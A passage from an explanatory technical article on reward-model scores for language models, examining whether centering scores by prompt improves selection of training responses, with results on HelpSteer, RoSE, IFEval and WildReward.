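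The formula also shows on which datasets centering should help. Perfect centering removes all variance between prompts from the scores, leaving a correlation of ρ_W √(1 − S_h). If scores vary between prompts but ratings don't (S_h = 0), centering always increases the correlation, by 41 percent when the score share is 0.5. But if the rating share is 0.26 and the score share is 0.55, centering reduces the correlation whenever ρ_B is more than about three quarters of ρ_W.

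### Measuring the quality of a selection

Modrzejewski and Radzikowski's Poolwise protocol tests prompt-level differences by their effect on selection from a pool of responses to many prompts. Each response has a quality label from outside the reward model. The protocol keeps the highest-scoring responses (30 percent of the pool in the main tests) and reports their average quality. Random selection would on average match the quality of the whole pool, and sorting by the labels themselves gives the best possible result. The protocol reports accuracy within prompts separately.

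When a correction changes the selection, its effect equals

(share of the selection exchanged) × (mean quality of the promoted responses − mean quality of the displaced ones).

The main pool comes from the validation split of HelpSteer. It has 378 prompts with four responses each, and a single annotator independently rated the helpfulness of each response from 0 to 4. Keeping 30 percent leaves 454 of the 1,512 responses. Random selection gives a mean rating of 2.83, and the best possible selection gives 3.73.

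For reference centering, Modrzejewski and Radzikowski generated twelve other responses to each prompt, six from each of two small language models, and subtracted their mean score. They tested six reward models with 7 to 8 billion parameters, three trained on preference pairs and three on ratings.

| Reward model | Training data | Share exchanged | Mean rating, promoted | Mean rating, displaced | Change in selected rating |
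|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Skywork V2 (Qwen3) | Pairs | 0.50 | 2.65 | 3.31 | −0.333 |
| Skywork (Llama 3.1) | Pairs | 0.50 | 2.71 | 3.24 | −0.264 |
| Tulu 3 | Pairs | 0.38 | 2.76 | 3.15 | −0.148 |
| URM | Ratings | 0.31 | 2.79 | 3.27 | −0.150 |
| ArmoRM | Ratings | 0.28 | 2.84 | 3.30 | −0.128 |
| DPA | Ratings | 0.23 | 2.92 | 3.21 | −0.066 |

Centering lowered selection quality for all six models, and every 95 percent interval for the change lies below zero. Pairwise accuracy didn't change, as expected. Selecting by Skywork V2's raw scores achieved about half of the possible improvement over random selection, while selecting by its centered scores achieved about an eighth.

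Selecting responses by raw score gave mean ratings of 3.20 to 3.33, and the models trained on pairs did almost as well as those trained on ratings. This is surprising, because the Bradley–Terry loss doesn't constrain prompt levels, but it fits the idea that a network trained on many prompts tends to use one scale for all of them. Prior exposure to the ratings doesn't explain the result, since ArmoRM and DPA, the two models with documented training on HelpSteer, lost the least.

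### Why centering lowered quality

Noise in the references isn't the main cause, because with twelve references per prompt, sampling noise accounted for only 2 to 4 percent of the variance between the reference means. The researchers also tried subtracting a fraction of the reference mean, choosing the fraction on half of the prompts and testing it on the other half. The best fraction was zero in every case but one, where it was a tenth.

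In another test, they predicted ratings from the centered score and the reference mean, each with its own weight. Equal weights reproduce the raw score, and a weight of zero on the reference mean reproduces the centered score. Compared with raw scores, the fitted weights changed the selected rating by −0.011 to +0.018, with no clear improvement for any model. For this pool, the raw scores already gave about the right weight to the prompt level.

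For both Skywork models, a predictor that used only prompt-level information (which prompts had good responses) did better than one that used only centered scores (which responses to a given prompt were better). For the Llama-based model, the prompt-level predictor selected responses with a mean rating of 3.15, compared with 2.95 for the predictor that used centered scores.

Poolwise calculates the best selection possible when each prompt's responses stay in the reward model's order and only the number taken from each prompt can change. For Skywork V2, raw selection falls 0.46 points short of the best possible result. Taking the wrong number of responses from each prompt accounts for 0.425 of this. Misordered responses account for only 0.035, so a more accurate ranking within prompts would have added little here. Part of the 0.425 is unattainable, because the ideal selection benefits from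 lucky errors in ratings by a single annotator.

Centering made the allocation worse. Depending on the model, it took 29 to 102 fewer responses from the third of prompts whose candidates annotators had rated highest and 28 to 91 more from the third rated lowest. The loss appeared at every fraction of the pool the researchers tried keeping, from 10 to 70 percent. Claude Sonnet 5.5 and Claude Haiku 5.5, which scored responses directly as judges, lost 0.098 and 0.215 points.

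The size of the loss also depends on the references. A reference mean contains the prompt's offset, but it also reflects how well the reference models answered the prompt. If the reference models and the models that wrote the candidates both do poorly on a prompt, subtracting the mean removes a real difference in quality. Using only the six references from Qwen3-1.7B lowered the selected rating by a further 0.03 to 0.09 points, while six from Phi-3.5-mini gave smaller losses than six from either original model. With the Phi references, DPA's loss was only 0.02 and no longer clearly different from zero. All the reference models were small, and their responses were typically more than twice as long as the HelpSteer responses, so references more like the candidates might give different results.

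### Summaries and instruction following

The researchers repeated the test on two pools with other measures of quality. One pool, from RoSE, had eight summaries for each of 500 news articles, with human judgements of how many of the reference summary's facts each one included. Centering lowered the selected summaries' recall of these facts for five of six reward models, by up to 0.052 on a scale from 0 to 1. The drop was clear for four of the five. For the sixth model, ArmoRM, recall rose by 0.003, which could easily be chance.

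IFEval consists of 541 prompts with instructions that a program can check, such as a word limit. The pool had six responses per prompt. Centering lowered the share of selected responses that met every instruction by 5.9 to 10.7 percentage points, and all six intervals for the change lie below zero. The differences between prompts are certainly real here, because a program checks whether each response passes. All six responses passed for 218 prompts and all six failed for 54. The 218 prompts supply 1,308 passing responses, and only 974 responses are selected, so a reward model that scored those responses highest could select almost perfectly without ranking the responses within any prompt.

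This also shows a limit of using average quality as a goal. A selection of only easy prompts would pass every check but might teach a language model little. Modrzejewski and Radzikowski detected no downstream benefit from better selection in the DPO comparison described earlier, though that test was too weak to rule one out.

### Training on prompt means

Centering tests existing scores. To find out whether a reward model can learn better prompt levels, Modrzejewski and Radzikowski trained new ones on ratings. For one prompt with scores r_j and ratings h_j, let e_j = r_j − h_j be the errors, and let a bar mark an average over the responses. The usual squared error splits into two parts:

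mean of e_j² = mean of (e_j − ē)² + (r̄ − h̄)².

The term with e_j − ē depends only on differences between responses to the same prompt, so adding an offset to all of that prompt's scores doesn't change it. The last term, the mean term, pulls the prompt's mean score toward its mean rating. One group of models trained on the full loss. A second group trained with the mean ratings shuffled among prompts, which keeps the overall spread of targets but matches them to the wrong prompts. A third group trained without the mean term.

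Everything else was the same, including the starting weights and data order within each of five matched seeds. The models were Qwen3 with 0.6 and 1.7 billion parameters, trained on four responses to each of 5,239 HelpSteer prompts. The table gives results on 1,123 unseen prompts, where random selection would give 2.85 and the best possible selection 3.81.

| Size | Prompt-mean target | Mean rating of selected responses | Pairwise accuracy, % |
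|---|---|---|---|
| 1.7B | Correct | 3.345 | 75.3 |
| 1.7B | Shuffled | 3.234 | 74.7 |
| 1.7B | None | 3.226 | 76.1 |
| 0.6B | Correct | 3.297 | 73.4 |
| 0.6B | Shuffled | 3.175 | 73.7 |
| 0.6B | None | 3.202 | 74.2 |

At 1.7 billion parameters, correct targets improved selection by 0.118 points over no target, with an interval of 0.072 to 0.160. The difference was positive for every seed at both model sizes. Shuffled targets brought no similar benefit, so the improvement came from matching each prompt with its correct mean. Correct targets lowered pairwise accuracy by just under one percentage point. Among the larger models, the type with the highest accuracy had the worst selection.

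The pair-sum penalty amounts to using this loss with every prompt's target mean set to zero, which would teach the reward model that all prompts have equally good responses. The experiment didn't include such a target, so its effect on selection is unmeasured, but it would be surprising if it worked as well as correct means.

A second version of the experiment used 6,667 preference pairs and their ratings from HelpSteer2. On the HelpSteer validation pool, the 1.7-billion-parameter models with correct means selected responses rated 0.060 points higher than models without a mean target and 0.180 points higher than Bradley–Terry models. This comparison isolates the effect of the means less well, because the models with correct means also had the highest pairwise accuracy of the four, at 68.1 percent.

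The result is consistent with the finding that average ratings in HelpSteer2 differ between prompts no more than chance would produce. When a prompt has two responses, both can be good or both can be bad by luck. Training the reward model to match their mean rating therefore gives it information about their absolute quality that a comparison between them does not provide.

### Scores that vary more than human ratings

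HelpSteer2 also provides the strongest evidence that part of the prompt level is an artefact. On its validation set, the between-prompt share of the six reward models' scores is 0.34 to 0.64. For human helpfulness ratings of the same responses, it is −0.01, with an interval of −0.11 to 0.10 (the estimate can fall slightly below zero by chance). Noise in the ratings can't explain the difference, because correcting for it means dividing the human share by a number below one, which would still leave it near zero.

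The rating procedure might explain some of it. In HelpSteer, a separate annotator rated each response. In HelpSteer2, annotators rated the responses to a prompt in sequence, so they may have marked one response down because the other was better, which would hide differences between prompts. The datasets also used different annotators and sources of responses, and Modrzejewski and Radzikowski couldn't separate these causes.

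On HelpSteer, the scores of 18 released models have shares of 0.45 to 0.65, compared with 0.26 for the human ratings. Noise matters more here because each rating comes from one person. Correcting for it raises the human share to between 0.32 and 0.55, depending on how reliable one annotator is. A higher share doesn't prove that the scores are worse, because a strictly increasing transformation, such as squaring positive scores, can change the share without changing which responses score highest.

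According to the formula above, centering should help most on HelpSteer2. But the researchers report only a weak test there, using the other response to the same prompt as the sole reference. The noise from one reference roughly cancels the benefit of removing a share of 0.5. As expected, the correlation with ratings changed little, rising slightly for four models and falling for two. The average rating of the top 30 percent fell for all six, by 0.01 to 0.24. A test with twelve separate references would be more informative.

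When the researchers gave the reward models every HelpSteer response under one fixed instruction, the six models' shares stayed between 0.47 and 0.79. Responses to the same prompt resemble each other in topic and style, and reward models score these features regardless of the question. But the correlation between prompts' mean scores and mean ratings fell from between 0.40 and 0.58 to between −0.03 and 0.15. The useful part of the prompt-level differences therefore depends on reading the response together with its prompt, while much of the rest seems to come from the kind of text.

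Prompt length is a more specific artefact. As described earlier, released models scored responses to long single-turn prompts lower than human ratings justified. With multi-turn conversations included, responses to the longer half of HelpSteer2's prompts scored 0.21 to 0.73 standard deviations lower than responses to the shorter half, while the human ratings differed by only 0.06. The presence of a long prompt in the reward model's input doesn't fully explain the gap, because for most models, responses to long and short single-turn prompts still scored substantially differently under the fixed instruction.

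Prompt levels were barely informative on a set of Reddit posts, with votes on the replies used as the measure of quality. Modrzejewski and Radzikowski compared a post's mean score on half of its replies with the mean votes on the other half and found correlations of 0.00 to 0.09, while the votes on the two halves correlated at 0.54. Popular posts attract more votes on every reply, so part of the variation in votes doesn't reflect quality, but the result is still a reason to be cautious about relying on raw levels in a new domain.

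### Ratings and user satisfaction

Prompt levels mix real and accidental differences, so developers may do better to train on data that determine the level, such as ratings, than to remove it. *HelpSteer2-Preference* combined ratings with preferences. The resulting 70-billion-parameter model has a between-prompt share of 0.27 on HelpSteer2, the lowest of the 17 scorers that Modrzejewski and Radzikowski compared there, though still well above the human value. Its training data included HelpSteer2, which may explain the low share. Adding ratings to the training doesn't necessarily keep scores on the rating scale, since some of this model's scores fall far below it.

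In *WildReward*, Peng, Qi and colleagues (2026) used the reactions of ordinary users instead. They took conversations from WildChat, a public collection of chats with language models, and had a model classify each follow-up message by what it implied about the previous response, from explicit rejection to explicit satisfaction. After dropping neutral cases, they had about 186,000 responses with labels from 1 to 4. The reward model estimates the probability that the label exceeds 1, 2 and 3, and its score is 1 plus the sum of these probabilities. Each response has its own label, so shifting all the scores for a prompt changes the loss.

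To test comparisons across prompts, Peng and colleagues took 948 held-out responses that users had received well or badly. They measured how often a well-received response outscored a badly received one, usually from a different conversation. WildReward did significantly better than several Bradley–Terry models, but the test labels came from the same classification method as its training labels, which favours it. In the Poolwise test on HelpSteer, responses selected by WildReward's raw scores had a mean rating of 3.24, within the range of the other models. Centering the scores lowered this mean by 0.165.

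The 8-billion-parameter version had a pairwise accuracy of 86.0 percent on RewardBench, below most of the eight models in the comparison. But it scored 69.7 percent on the hard pairs of RM-Bench, where the best of the eight scored 62.8 percent.

Satisfaction labels are unreliable for harmful requests because users often react badly to a justified refusal. Peng and colleagues used a language model to find and correct about 572 such labels. When they trained a 4-billion-parameter model without this step, its accuracy on pairs where refusing was right fell from 90.4 to 28.5 percent. The same complaints could also lower the overall score level for every prompt that deserves a refusal, which would recreate the gap between helpful and harmless scores in HH-RLHF.

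### Comparisons between prompts

The remaining option is to have annotators compare responses to different prompts. Sun and colleagues proved that, under certain assumptions, annotators should label these pairs more reliably than same-prompt pairs. In one of their examples, annotators label 67.5 percent of same-prompt pairs correctly. If average quality varies as much between prompts as response quality varies within a prompt, the quality difference in a cross-prompt pair has twice the variance of that in a same-prompt pair, and annotators label 72.5 percent of cross-prompt pairs correctly.

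Their experiments used the helpful and harmless parts of HH-RLHF, with 40,000 simulated comparisons in the main setting. They judged each reward model by the quality of the response it picked from 500 candidates for the same prompt. Training on cross-prompt pairs generally led to better picks than training on same-prompt pairs. The advantage was greatest when the two responses to a prompt were similar in quality, and it mostly disappeared when they paired each prompt's best response with its worst.

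These results show that the comparisons can improve rankings within prompts, but not that scores became comparable across prompts, because a prompt's offset doesn't change which response best-of-n sampling selects. The labels came from existing reward models rather than people, so any arbitrary offsets in those models would have carried over into the labels. The experiments also treated the two parts of HH-RLHF as separate datasets, so they didn't compare a helpful response with a harmless one.

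Neither did any of the Poolwise tests, which measured helpfulness, recall of facts and compliance with instructions. It remains unknown how much of the 2.9-point gap between the HH-RLHF midpoints is real. Human comparisons between the two categories could measure this fairly cheaply. If the gap is a single constant and the pairs are evenly matched, n independent comparisons estimate it with a standard error of about 2/√n on the Bradley–Terry scale, so 400 comparisons would give a standard error of about 0.1. Unevenly matched pairs would require more comparisons. It would be harder to word the question so that annotators agree on what makes, for example, a refusal to help a stalker better or worse than a packing list.
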